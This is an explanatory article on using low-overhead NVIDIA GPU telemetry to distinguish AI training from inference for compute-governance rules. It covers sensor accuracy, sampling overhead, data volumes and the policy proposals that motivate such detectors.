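# Zero-overhead GPU telemetry as a basis for monitoring AI computing

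## Why would anyone monitor AI computing through the chips?

Developers train and run most AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out very large numbers of simple calculations at the same time, or on similar chips such as Google's TPUs. These chips are all called accelerators. While it works, a GPU continuously reports physical readings such as its power draw, temperature and memory use, which are known as telemetry. Data centres use telemetry to keep their hardware working properly, and collecting it hardly slows the chip down (hence "zero-overhead"). Some researchers now propose using it to find out what kind of AI work a chip is doing without looking at the model, the data or the code.

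Interest in monitoring AI computing through the chips comes from rules that apply once a developer uses more than a certain amount of computing to train a model. Governments have written some of these rules, and researchers have proposed others. Anyone checking compliance has to find out whether a data center's chips are training a model, and the people who own or rent the chips may not want to say.

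### Training, inference and the FLOP

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is a very long list of numbers, called weights, with a recipe for combining them with an input. To use a language model, software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and multiplies them through one layer of weights after another to predict the next token. This calculation is called a forward pass, and a chatbot's answer takes roughly one per token. Running a model this way, which leaves its weights unchanged, is called inference.

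Training also begins with a forward pass, on a batch of examples for which the developer already has the right answers. The software measures how far off the predictions were. It then runs a backward pass, which works back through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and an optimizer update, which adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats these steps with the next batch. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a large training run as making thousands or millions of these updates on hundreds or thousands of chips over weeks or months.

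The extra steps in training take a lot of computation. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, put the backward pass at about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass. This is because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two of about the same size in the backward pass, one to compute the corrections to that layer's weights and one to carry the error to the layer before. A training step therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the same text through the finished model, and it uses more energy. However, a chip in training does not always draw more power than a chip in inference, since a busy inference server can keep its GPUs working hard all day. Any software that separates the two has to look for differences in the pattern of the readings.

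The boundary between training and inference is also not entirely clear. In fine-tuning, a developer adjusts a finished model with a smaller set of examples, which is training on a small scale. Reinforcement learning alternates between inference, in which the model produces many attempts at a task, and training, in which software shifts the weights toward the attempts that scored well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) classes both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training because both change the weights.

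The usual unit for the amount of computing is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. (FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.) In the simplest kind of network, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token during the forward pass, so that pass takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token. The backward pass adds about 4, so training takes roughly 6 × weights × tokens. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

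The H100 is a data-centre GPU from NVIDIA. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen of them, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. At the same speed per chip, 12,000 H100s would perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months.

### Why rules attach to computing

A government that wants to restrain the most capable AI models, or at least know about them, could in principle target data, algorithms, people or hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that hardware is the best target. Hardware is physical, and a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts and sits in a building that needs permits, cooling and a grid connection. It is also countable, since chips have serial numbers and rated speeds. Its owner can shut a user out, and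 capacity that one customer is using isn't available to another. Data and algorithms lack these properties. Once someone publishes them, anyone can copy them for free, and they are hard to restrict. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

The supply is also unusually concentrated. NVIDIA designs the great majority of AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips that go into them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce those logic chips. Scher and colleagues, who give these figures, note that China has its own emerging supply chain.

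Monitoring AI computing matters because the amount of computing affects what a model can do. Sastry and colleagues report that the computing behind notable models doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023, and that developers paid for it because larger runs reliably gave better models. Computing is still only a proxy for capability. Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit training by the capabilities of the resulting model, but nobody can confidently predict those before the run.

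Computing also becomes a worse stand-in for capability over time. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate holds, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^22 in three years, and a fixed threshold would let through steadily more capable systems. They propose restricting research on better algorithms as well, which is far more intrusive than monitoring chips. Sastry and colleagues raise a different worry, that some narrow models can be dangerous with very little computing, and a rule about large training runs would not cover those models.

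Shavit gives the clearest reason why the rules single out training. It is the only stage at which the most capable models need a great many specialised chips in one place. Once a model exists, anyone who holds its weights can copy them undetectably and run them on consumer GPUs. Policing that would mean surveillance of people's home computers, which Shavit rejects on ethical grounds.

### Proposals and rules since 2023

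Shavit's paper, from March 2023, set out the first detailed design for using chips to check compliance with rules on AI training. The design requires much more of the chips than telemetry does. Each AI chip's firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and the developer keeps a record of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors later pick a random sample of chips and re-run parts of the recorded training to check that it produces the weights in the snapshots. Tracking the chip supply ensures that nobody keeps a second stock of chips hidden from the inspectors.

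Because the snapshots tie each chip to a particular model, a scheme like this could check quite specific rules, such as rules about the training data. But it depends on several things that did not exist. Shavit presents the design as a set of open technical problems and notes that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features it would need. Telemetry readings, by contrast, are already available, but they don't show which model or data is involved.

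Seven months later, in October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the first US rule with a computing threshold. It required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 FLOP to the federal government, along with their cybersecurity and risk-management practices. It also called for cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when those customers trained highly capable models. The order relied largely on developers' own reports. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) used it as a case study, found that it lacked robust means of verifying compliance or responding to violations, and proposed that cloud companies fill the gap. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but similar thresholds remain elsewhere, including in the European Union's AI Act.

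Uncertainty about what the chips are doing is a bigger problem for a prohibition than for a reporting rule. In 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, drafted an international agreement to prohibit large training runs. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in the executive order. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Developers could continue to train models that predate the agreement, up to 10^23 FLOP. The draft has no signatories, and Scher and colleagues describe the numbers as best guesses and concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist.

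The draft is relevant to telemetry because it allows inference to continue. People could keep using existing chatbots, and countries could keep owning AI chips, as long as inspectors could see that nobody was using the chips for large-scale training. Scher and colleagues therefore begin their account of chip monitoring with the task of telling inference on existing models from the training of new ones, and they list power and heat measurements among the possible methods. If inspectors cannot get enough assurance, the chips must be switched off. The exemption for inference rests on a judgement from August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough for their inference to speed up the creation of superintelligence. According to the draft, checking also becomes harder the longer capabilities advance.

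Robi Rahman, who wrote the 2026 telemetry paper with Sabiha Tajdari, works at the same institute as Scher and colleagues, who thank him for comments on their draft. The best-known proposal that needs a training detector therefore comes from the same institute as a leading attempt to build one. That is a reason to want replications from elsewhere, though not to disbelieve the experiments.

### Four things a verifier may want to know

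A verifier is any party that checks how someone else uses the chips. It may want to know where the chips are, who is using them, what kind of work they are doing, and how much of it. People often call all of this "monitoring", although the tools for answering each question have little in common.

Registers and inspections are ways to establish where chips are, as perhaps in future are chips that can prove their own location. Scher and colleagues' draft, for example, would require each country to list, within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, with its location and the type, number and serial numbers of the chips. Identifying the user requires customer checks like those banks make. Cloud companies already hold names, billing addresses and bank details, though Heim and colleagues note that a customer can falsify much of this.

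Even if a verifier knows that a data centre's 10,000 GPUs are registered and where they are, it cannot tell whether they are serving a chatbot or training its successor. Rahman and Tajdari raise this objection to schemes that only register and locate chips. Inference, the work of answering users' queries, is a large part of AI computing. Sastry and colleagues quote Google's estimate that inference took 60 percent of the energy it used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021, and figures of 80 to 90 percent from NVIDIA and Amazon's cloud business. These numbers are old and come from the companies themselves, but if they are roughly right, a rule that treated every busy GPU as suspect would mostly flag GPUs running inference.

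Heim and colleagues call the third task workload classification and the fourth compute accounting. The billing record already sets an upper limit on the FLOP a customer could have used to train a model, which is the number of chips times their top speed times the hours rented. The true figure may be much lower, because rented chips sit idle or run below their top speed. Readings of chip activity can in principle bring the estimate closer to the true figure.

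The amount of computing a customer uses means little unless a monitor also knows what kind it was. The 100-billion-weight model from the example above uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP on each token it processes, so five trillion tokens of ordinary service take 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the 2025 draft would ban a training run. Even if all the computing was training, a large total doesn't show whether the customer trained one big model or fifty small ones.

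Telemetry mainly shows what kind of work the chips are doing and how much of it. It cannot find an undeclared data centre, and it does not include the customer's name. It also does not show the work's purpose because, as Shavit observes, training a model for social benefit and training one for crime require the same hardware and differ at most in the code and data.

### Who watches whom

How much a verifier can rely on the readings depends on who controls the machine that produces them. Most of the proposals involve one of two situations.

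In one case, a cloud company monitors a tenant, a customer who rents its GPUs. The company owns the hardware and runs the system software underneath the tenant's programs. The tenant decides what the GPU computes but, in the arrangement that Rahman and Tajdari assume, has no part in how the company takes its readings. Heim and colleagues have this situation in mind, and it needs little new equipment. In six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, commercial providers told them that companies often already collect such technical data to tune their services. Motive is more likely to be the problem, since the company earns its money from the tenant it is supposed to monitor. Heim and colleagues argue that the law should oblige cloud companies to serve as intermediaries for AI regulation.

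In the other situation, an outside verifier watches an operator, the party that runs the hardware. The verifier may be a national regulator checking a company or a foreign state checking a rival. The operator controls all the software on the machine, including the software that reports the readings. Shavit models such an operator as a "covert adversary", one that will break the rules if it can still appear to comply. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their method works here only if something in the hardware prevents the operator from disabling, altering or faking the readings.

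In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider the hardest case, a state determined to hide what it does with thousands of chips. A verifier would have to confirm that the declared uses of computing are what the state claims, and rule out undeclared uses in both known and hidden data centres. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of checking, which include security features inside the chips, sensors attached to the chips, whistleblowers and national intelligence. Many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested, and Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Telemetry could help with the known data centres, but a verifier would need other methods for the hidden ones.

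Some leading AI firms manage their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the cloud companies that host them, as Heim and colleagues point out. In these cases, a check by the cloud company amounts to self-reporting, because the cloud company is either the AI firm itself or a close ally. A government that wanted an independent check on those firms would be in the same position as the outside verifier, even within its own country.

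## What do GPUs report, and does reading it cost anything?

Rahman and Tajdari's training detector collects nine readings from each GPU once a second. All nine come from the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), a software interface that NVIDIA ships with its GPU driver. Programs can call NVML without administrator rights, and the command-line tool nvidia-smi prints the same values.

Interpreting the readings takes some knowledge of the chip. An NVIDIA GPU contains many small processors called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). The A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, has 108. Each SM includes tensor cores, circuits that only do matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in AI. The SMs share a large memory on the same board, which holds a model's weights while the GPU uses them. PCIe connects the GPU to the rest of the server, and in most AI servers a faster connection, NVLink,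 joins the GPUs to each other. Software sends work to the GPU as a series of kernels, small programs that each carry out one step, such as a matrix multiplication.

The names of the readings don't reliably indicate what they measure, so the table also lists what a newcomer might think each one measures.

| Reading | What it measures | Easy to mistake for |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization (%) | Share of recent time in which at least one kernel was running | How hard the chip worked |
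| Memory utilization (%) | Share of recent time in which the GPU was reading or writing its memory | How full the memory is |
| Memory used (MB) | Memory that software has claimed | Memory that holds useful data |
| Power draw (W) | Electrical power going into the whole board | Average power since the last reading |
| Temperature (°C) | Heat of the chip | What the chip is doing now |
| SM clock (MHz) | Speed at which the SMs step through instructions | Whether the SMs have any work |
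| Memory clock (MHz) | Speed at which the memory runs | How much data moves |
| PCIe sent and PCIe received (MB/s; two readings) | Data moving between the GPU and the rest of the server | Traffic between GPUs |

### Utilization and memory

GPU utilization causes the most confusion. The *nvmlUtilization_t* entry in NVIDIA's NVML reference defines it as the percentage of the past sample period during which one or more kernels were running, so it doesn't measure how much of the chip they used. A tiny kernel that occupies one of an A100's 108 SMs for the whole period gives the same 100 percent utilization as a training run that fills all 108. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and a full second, depending on the product. On a GPU with the shortest period, polling once a second covers only a sixth of the time.

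Even so, the basic utilization figure is a rough guide to activity in an ordinary mix of scientific jobs. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, compared several activity measures with power consumption over four weeks on 208 H100s at RWTH Aachen University in Germany. The utilization figure had a correlation of 0.79 with power, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. A finer measure, the average share of SMs with work on them, reached 0.95.

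NVIDIA defines memory utilization as the percentage of the sample period during which the GPU was reading or writing its main memory, not as how full that memory is. A GPU that has loaded a 70-gigabyte model and is waiting for a user's first question has a memory utilization close to zero, although its "memory used" is at least 70 gigabytes.

Memory used measures how much memory software has reserved, which can be more than it needs. PyTorch, a widely used framework for training, keeps memory it has finished with for reuse. Inference servers often reserve most of the free memory when they start, to store intermediate results for later conversations. Two GPUs with very different models can therefore show nearly the same figure, and how the figure changes after a job starts is often more informative than its level.

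### How good is the power sensor?

Rahman and Tajdari expect their detector to rely more on power readings as operators learn to disguise the other signals, because the extra arithmetic of training has to use energy. The accuracy of the built-in power sensor therefore matters more than the accuracy of the other readings, and researchers have studied it far more closely.

Current for the GPU passes through a resistor of very low, known resistance, and a small chip measures the voltage across it. Dividing that voltage by the resistance gives the current, and multiplying the current by the supply voltage gives the power. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested how nvidia-smi reports the result on more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs of over 25 models. They wrote a program that switches a GPU between high and low power in a chosen pattern, and compared the reported values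 with that pattern. On about 20 GPUs that they could physically handle, they also wired a separate meter between the power supply and the card and took 5,000 measurements a second.

Yang and colleagues found two kinds of error. The first is in the size of the reading. NVIDIA claimed in its nvidia-smi documentation that readings were accurate to within 5 watts, but in most cases the error was up to about 5 percent, which is 35 watts for an H100 drawing its maximum of 700 watts. A percentage error makes sense, because manufacturers make resistors to within a percentage of their stated value. The error on any one card is very consistent. When Yang and colleagues plotted reported against true power for a gaming GPU, the points fell almost perfectly on a straight line with slightly the wrong slope. A monitor can therefore trust a rise or fall on one GPU, but a 20-watt difference between two GPUs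 may come from the resistors. The errors may roughly cancel across thousands of GPUs, but this isn't guaranteed.

NVIDIA promises little about the accuracy of readings from current chips. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, a 2026 paper citing the NVML reference as it stood that October, the stated accuracy of 5 percent applies to Fermi and Kepler, two GPU generations from the early 2010s. The reference gives no accuracy figure for the A100's energy counter, which adds up the energy the card has used.

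The second, worse kind of error comes from when the GPU measures power. An A100 produces a new power value every 100 milliseconds, but that value is an average over only 25 of them and excludes whatever the GPU does in the other 75. In one test, Yang and colleagues ran the same kernel four times on an A100 within a third of a second, and nvidia-smi reported anything from 80 to 200 watts. The H100's "instant" power reading has the same gap, while its default reading is an average over the past second.

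A monitor that polls an A100 once a second picks up one value in ten. Each value covers 25 milliseconds, so the monitor measures power for 2.5 percent of the time. On an H100 with the default setting, the same monitor gets readings with little or no gap between them, but they blur anything that happens within a second.

Sparse sampling can also create false patterns. If each step of a training run on an A100 takes 0.9 seconds and power dips at the end of every step, a monitor that polls once a second takes each reading 0.1 seconds later in the step than the one before. Nine readings cover the whole cycle, so the record shows a smooth wave that repeats every nine seconds, although nothing in the GPU has that period. Engineers call this aliasing, and Yang and colleagues saw it on the A100 when their test program's period differed slightly from the sensor's. A slow wave like this still indicates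 repetitive activity, but software that treats its period as the length of a training step will be wrong.

Measuring energy is harder still, because it means adding up power over time. For a load that repeated every 100 milliseconds, the errors in measured energy on the A100 had a standard deviation of up to 30 percent. Yang and colleagues got this below 5 percent by inserting short pauses into the program, so that the sensor caught different parts of it on each pass. *PowerSensor3* (2025), a paper on an external power meter, reports that researchers who study GPU energy use similarly run each kernel for far longer than otherwise necessary to collect enough readings. A monitor cannot use either method, because it cannot change the workload.

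These measurement problems probably harm a detector less than their size suggests, because a detector uses many seconds of readings at once and relies mainly on the shape of the power curve. A steady error of 5 percent leaves that shape intact, and a one-second delay hardly matters in a thirty-second window. Rahman and Tajdari's comparison with a wall-socket meter, on one desktop computer, also suggests that the built-in reading follows changes in GPU power. The gaps matter more when calculating how much computing a GPU did from the energy it used.

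### Temperature, clocks and PCIe traffic

Temperature follows power with a delay, because the chip and its cooling take time to warm up and cool down, so it gives a smoothed record of recent power use. A GPU that has just finished a long job is still hot while idle. Temperature also depends on cooling, so the same job gives a higher reading in a poorly cooled rack. Data centres mainly watch temperature for faults. *Workload Classification & Health States*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes the institute's monitoring dashboard, which flags an H100 as hot at 95 °C.

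The SM clock is the rate at which the SMs step through their instructions, and the GPU adjusts it constantly. In an example from Wassermann and colleagues, it runs at 1,800 to 2,000 MHz under load and falls as low as 345 MHz when the GPU is idle. A high clock therefore means that the GPU is active, though its load may be very light. A reduced clock can mean either that the GPU is idle or that it is working so hard that it has reached its power or heat limit and slowed down. On data-centre GPUs the memory clock usually stays at one speed during use, so it probably adds the least information of the nine readings.

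The two PCIe readings give the rate at which data enters and leaves the GPU through its connection to the server. Each reading is a snapshot, so it can miss a burst of traffic. Wassermann and colleagues polled a GPU every 90 seconds and ran a 46-second workload between two polls. The ordinary readings never rose above 1. A newer pair of counters, which add up all traffic between polls, recorded averages of 13 and 22 in the two directions for the same interval. Polling once a second reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

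A more important gap is NVLink traffic, which none of the nine readings measures. When several GPUs in a server train a model together, they exchange corrections to the weights at every step, and in most AI servers they do this over NVLink. Rahman and Tajdari write that their classifier learned to recognise the NVLink traffic of certain kinds of multi-GPU training. This is puzzling, because elsewhere in the paper they list NVLink throughput among the additional signals a fuller monitor could use. With only the nine readings, the classifier can at best have picked up side effects of the traffic, such as a dip in power while the GPUs wait for each other.

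### Finer measurements

NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) is separate software for people who run large numbers of GPUs. It fills several of the gaps in the basic nine by reading counters inside the chip that record which parts were active. NVIDIA's guide to these measurements, *Profiling*, defines them as averages over an interval, which is one second by default and can be as short as 100 milliseconds.

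The most useful metrics are probably SM activity, tensor activity and memory activity. SM activity is the fraction of time in which an SM had at least one group of threads on it, averaged over all the SMs. The tiny kernel running on one SM of an A100 gives a utilization of 100 percent but an SM activity of just under 1 percent. Tensor activity is the fraction of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were working, and memory activity is the fraction in which data moved to or from the GPU's main memory. DCGM also measures traffic over NVLink and separates arithmetic by precision (how many bits each number takes up). This helps to distinguish scientific simulations, which often use 64-bit numbers, from AI, which mostly uses 16 bits or fewer.

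These measurements are ambiguous too. An SM activity of 20 percent can mean that a kernel used a fifth of the SMs for the whole interval or all of them for a fifth of it. An SM also counts as active while its threads are waiting for data from memory. Tensor activity isn't a count of FLOP. When NVIDIA ran a program designed to load the tensor cores of an A100, tensor activity reached about 93 percent while the chip performed about 253 trillion operations a second, 81 percent of its rated maximum of 312 trillion.

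The Kempner Institute's dashboard, built to help data-centre staff find wasted capacity, combines these numbers into a "real utilization" score. By default, the score is 35 percent SM activity, 35 percent tensor activity, 20 percent memory activity and 10 percent a measure of whether the GPU's engine was running at all. If the tiny kernel barely touches the memory or the tensor cores, it scores 0.35 × 1 + 0.10 × 100, or about 10 percent, while NVML's utilization shows 100. The dashboard then uses fixed thresholds to place the GPU in one of twelve categories. If tensor activity is at least 50 percent and SM activity at least 60, it labels the work "tensor-heavy compute", which the Kempner Institute describes as training or large-scale inference. Finding wasted capacity doesn't require separating the two, but the shared category shows how similar they can look in a single reading.

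Since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, a part of NVML called GPM has offered most of DCGM's finer measurements without the extra software. Wassermann and colleagues checked two of them, SM activity and a related measure of how many threads each SM holds, against Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's detailed tool for analysing kernels. The raw values were off by an average of 28 and 9 percentage points, respectively.

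Wassermann and colleagues removed most of that error by correcting for the changing clock and for time in which no kernel was running, which reduced the differences to about 2 points and 1 point. The clock matters because GPM averages over clock cycles, and an idle GPU slows its clock, so idle time contributes fewer cycles than busy time. A GPU that is fully busy for 30 seconds at 2,000 MHz and idle for 30 seconds at 345 MHz is busy for 50 percent of the minute but for 85 percent of its clock cycles. A verifier who used the raw values could be badly wrong about how busy a GPU had been.

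Rahman and Tajdari deliberately left out all of these finer measurements to learn how well monitoring could work with only the lowest-overhead and most widely available readings. These readings are available on every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016.

### AMD, Google and Huawei

Other makers' chips report similar things. AMD's equivalent of nvidia-smi is rocm-smi. Omnia, an open-source toolkit for setting up computing clusters, collects readings from NVIDIA and AMD GPUs every 10 seconds by default and stores them in the same database, according to its documentation, *DCGM Metrics*. Google's tpu-info and Huawei's npu-smi report basics such as the memory in use and how busy the processing units are.

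Readings with similar names may not measure the same thing, however. *PowerSensor3* reports that AMD's Radeon HD 7970 estimates its power from the chip's activity instead of measuring it, and updates the estimate every millisecond. It also notes that only a few studies have examined the accuracy of AMD's sensors, so nobody has done for AMD what Yang and colleagues did for NVIDIA. A detector built on NVIDIA readings would need at least new training data for each of the other makers. Rahman and Tajdari tested only NVIDIA GPUs and leave this to future work. The gap matters especially for an international agreement, because China's domestic supply of AI chips comes largely from Huawei.

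### Is the overhead really zero?

Rahman and Tajdari write that polling NVML once a second "does not measurably burden or slow down the monitored workload", but they report no measurement to support this. An easy test would be to run the same job many times with polling and many times without, and compare how long it takes. They also don't say how much faster a monitor could sample before it slowed the GPU down.

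The claim is still very plausible. Yang and colleagues found that the power sensor starts measuring when the machine boots and follows a schedule that users cannot change. A query therefore just fetches a number that the hardware has already produced, and the program making the query runs on the server's main processor, not on the GPU. Ordinary practice also supports the claim. RWTH Aachen monitored its 208 H100s in normal operation for the whole four weeks, although only once a minute, and DCGM collects data once a second by default. Operators who pay tens of thousands of dollars for each GPU would probably not accept monitoring that noticeably slowed it.

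My main reservation concerns scale.

Rahman and Tajdari's largest test used eight GPUs in one server. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs wait for the slowest one at every step, so a delay of a few milliseconds on one server can hold up all the others. Polling may well be harmless at that scale too, but a test on eight GPUs can't show whether it is.

DCGM's finer measurements add somewhat more overhead, though it is hard to know how much. NVIDIA describes the overhead as low and recommends the measurements for continuous use, but its guide gives no figure. According to the guide, reading the counters also requires administrator rights, and older GPUs cannot collect every measurement at once. A V100, for example, cannot record SM activity and tensor activity together. According to NVIDIA's interface documentation, this limit applies to the Ampere generation, which includes the A100,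 and to earlier generations. DCGM works around the limit by switching between groups of measurements, but some values come back as zero if software requests them too often.

DCGM also conflicts with the tools that developers use to speed up their code, because both need the same counters. NVIDIA advises operators to pause DCGM's collection while a developer uses such a tool, and DCGM returns blank values in the meantime. These gaps are a small nuisance for a data centre, but a verifier would have to decide how to interpret them, since most would have an innocent explanation. Wassermann and colleagues saw no such conflict with GPM, which is a good reason to prefer it on newer chips.

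Developers' own tools add much more overhead. Those that record when each kernel starts and stops typically slow a language model by 10 to 20 percent. Nsight Compute measures what happens inside each kernel. Because the chip can track only some of its counters at a time, the tool usually runs the same kernel several times to collect them all, and restores memory before each repeat.

As a comparison, Rahman and Tajdari use WAVE, a system that Xu, Gong and colleagues presented in *Wave* at a computer architecture conference in March 2026. WAVE uses Nsight Compute to check whether a model answering queries is about as large as its provider claims. A customer paying for a large model could use such a check to detect whether the provider has substituted a smaller one. The project's code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, includes a test that times inference with and without the profiler on two gaming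 GPUs and an H100. This kind of overhead test is missing for NVML. Rahman and Tajdari put WAVE's overhead at 1,200 to 5,300 percent, so a one-minute job would take between 13 and 54 minutes.

No data centre could run all its work with that much overhead, but the comparison somewhat overstates WAVE's disadvantage, because WAVE doesn't need to run all the time. The repository's tests of minimum model size generate only two tokens. If a verifier profiled one second of work in every hour, even an overhead of 5,300 percent would add only 53 seconds, or about 1.5 percent, though the verifier would know nothing about the rest of the hour. A verifier might also want to use both methods, with continuous low-overhead readings to see what kind of work a GPU is doing and an occasional WAVE check on the model itself.

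### How much data would it produce?

Collecting the readings also takes a little network capacity and storage. If each reading is 4 bytes, nine of them come to 36 bytes per GPU per second. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs would then produce 3.6 megabytes a second, which is less than many home internet connections can carry. That adds up to about 311 gigabytes a day, or about 114 terabytes a year.

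Each set of readings also needs a time and a label for the GPU, which might add a third to its size. Compression would save more than that, since values such as the memory clock hardly change from one second to the next. Sampling every 100 milliseconds, the fastest that DCGM and GPM allow, would multiply the total by ten, to about 3.1 terabytes a day. A company with 100,000 GPUs can easily afford to store that. By the same arithmetic, all 445,310 sets of readings in Rahman and Tajdari's study would fit into about 16 megabytes.

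## How can software tell training from inference in these readings?

Software can look for the pattern that training produces in power, memory use and the rest of the nine readings, although no single reading shows whether a GPU is training a model. Training makes a GPU repeat the same few steps for hours or weeks, and some of those steps work the chip harder than others.

### What training does to the readings

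In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded GPU power ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 runs in which a server answered requests. After a start-up phase, a fine-tuning run repeats a loop of forward and backward passes. The forward pass briefly draws high power. The backward pass lasts longer, because it takes about twice the arithmetic, and its power varies more. The software often puts several small batches through both passes and adds up the corrections before it changes the weights, so one update can contain several of these cycles. It also occasionally saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Computation largely stops during the save, and power falls to a low plateau.

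The optimizer update is a different kind of work because memory speed limits it. AdamW, Wang and colleagues' default optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight. To update one weight, the GPU reads the weight, its correction and both averages, then writes back the weight and the averages. At 4 bytes per number, this moves 28 bytes for roughly a dozen arithmetic operations. An H100 can move 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so updating 4 billion weights takes at least 33 milliseconds. A monitor that polls once a second will rarely catch an update this short.

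When several GPUs train a model together, power also dips at every step while they exchange their corrections. Researchers at Microsoft Azure studied these dips to fit more servers into data centres with a fixed power supply. They published their first results in *POLCA* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2023) and a fuller, peer-reviewed version in *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024). In one test, eight A100s trained a small language model called RoBERTa, and each step lasted about a second. Power dipped slightly after the forward pass and more deeply at the end of the step, when it fell to 75 percent of the GPU's rated maximum. For another model, the second dip reached 20 percent, the level of an idle GPU.

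In a large training run, these dips happen across all the GPUs at once. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes the large power swings that occur as tens of thousands of GPUs alternate between computing and communicating. Patel and colleagues found that training in the production clusters they measured could change the power draw by 37.5 percent of the cluster's capacity within two seconds, while inference never changed it by more than 9 percent.

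Memory use climbs at the start of training as the software loads the weights and then makes room for the gradients, the optimizer's averages and the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. It then stays level because each step needs about the same space as the one before.

Inference can produce most of these signs too. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic and power, and then generates the reply one token at a time, which takes less power and lasts longer. The power draw of a single GPU serving irregular requests can therefore swing as sharply as it would during a training run. Memory use also levels off, since inference servers often reserve their memory at the start.

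Even regular repetition isn't unique to training. When Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests running, with replies of similar length, the requests tended to finish together and new ones started together, so power rose and fell at regular intervals. Requests from real users are less regular, but a company running a model on a long queue of similar documents might produce much the same pattern.

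### Why one number is not enough

Telling training from inference would be simpler if one quantity were always higher in training. A natural candidate is arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP a GPU performs for each byte it moves to or from its main memory. Training has a high arithmetic intensity because the GPU reads each weight once and uses it on thousands of tokens.

Arithmetic intensity comes from the roofline model, a standard way to work out what limits a program's speed:

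attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (the chip's maximum FLOP/s) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second. As arithmetic intensity increases, the attainable speed rises in a straight line until it reaches the chip's maximum, then stays flat. An H100 has a maximum of 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and a bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so the line goes flat at 989 / 3.35, or about 295 FLOP per byte. Memory bandwidth limits the speed below that point, and the arithmetic circuits limit it above.

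Suppose an H100 is generating a reply for one user. Each weight occupies 2 bytes and is used for 2 FLOP per token, so the arithmetic intensity is about 1 FLOP per byte. This limits the chip to 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, a third of one percent of its maximum. With 32 users at once, the chip reads each weight once for all of them, and the intensity rises to about 32, still far below training. But when the chip processes a prompt of several thousand tokens, it uses each weight several thousand times for each read from memory, as in training.

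To measure how often this kind of overlap occurs, Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training configurations on one H100 and compared their arithmetic intensity with that of training runs. In 101 of them (35 percent), the intensity fell within the training range. Image-recognition models entered the range when they processed many images at a time, and some newer image models did so with a single image. Prompt processing by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, matched training almost exactly. Its text generation did not, because reading from memory took up too much of the time.

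Rahman and Tajdari's test shows that no threshold on arithmetic intensity can separate all inference from training. But the 35 percent isn't an estimate of how often a real data centre would raise a false alarm, because they deliberately chose difficult cases and used small, old models and 32-bit numbers, while most AI work today uses 16 bits or fewer.

Arithmetic intensity is also hard to use in practice because the nine NVML readings don't include it. Calculating it requires counts of operations and bytes, but NVML's two utilization figures only give shares of time. The nearest substitutes are average power and average utilization, which also overlap between training and inference. Patel and colleagues found that both training and prompt processing often push a GPU to or above its rated maximum power.

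### Earlier classifiers

No single number is enough, so a detector has to combine many of them, and researchers were doing this for other purposes before anyone applied it to AI rules. Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, looked for programs that secretly use someone else's computer to earn cryptocurrency. Mining repeats one algorithm, much as training repeats its steps. They recorded 28 kinds of processor event, such as failed memory lookups, on two laptops and summarised each kind with 12 statistics. A classifier trained on the results separated 11 kinds of mining from 11 ordinary tasks almost perfectly, even with five-second samples. However, a classifier trained on one model of processor did not work on another.

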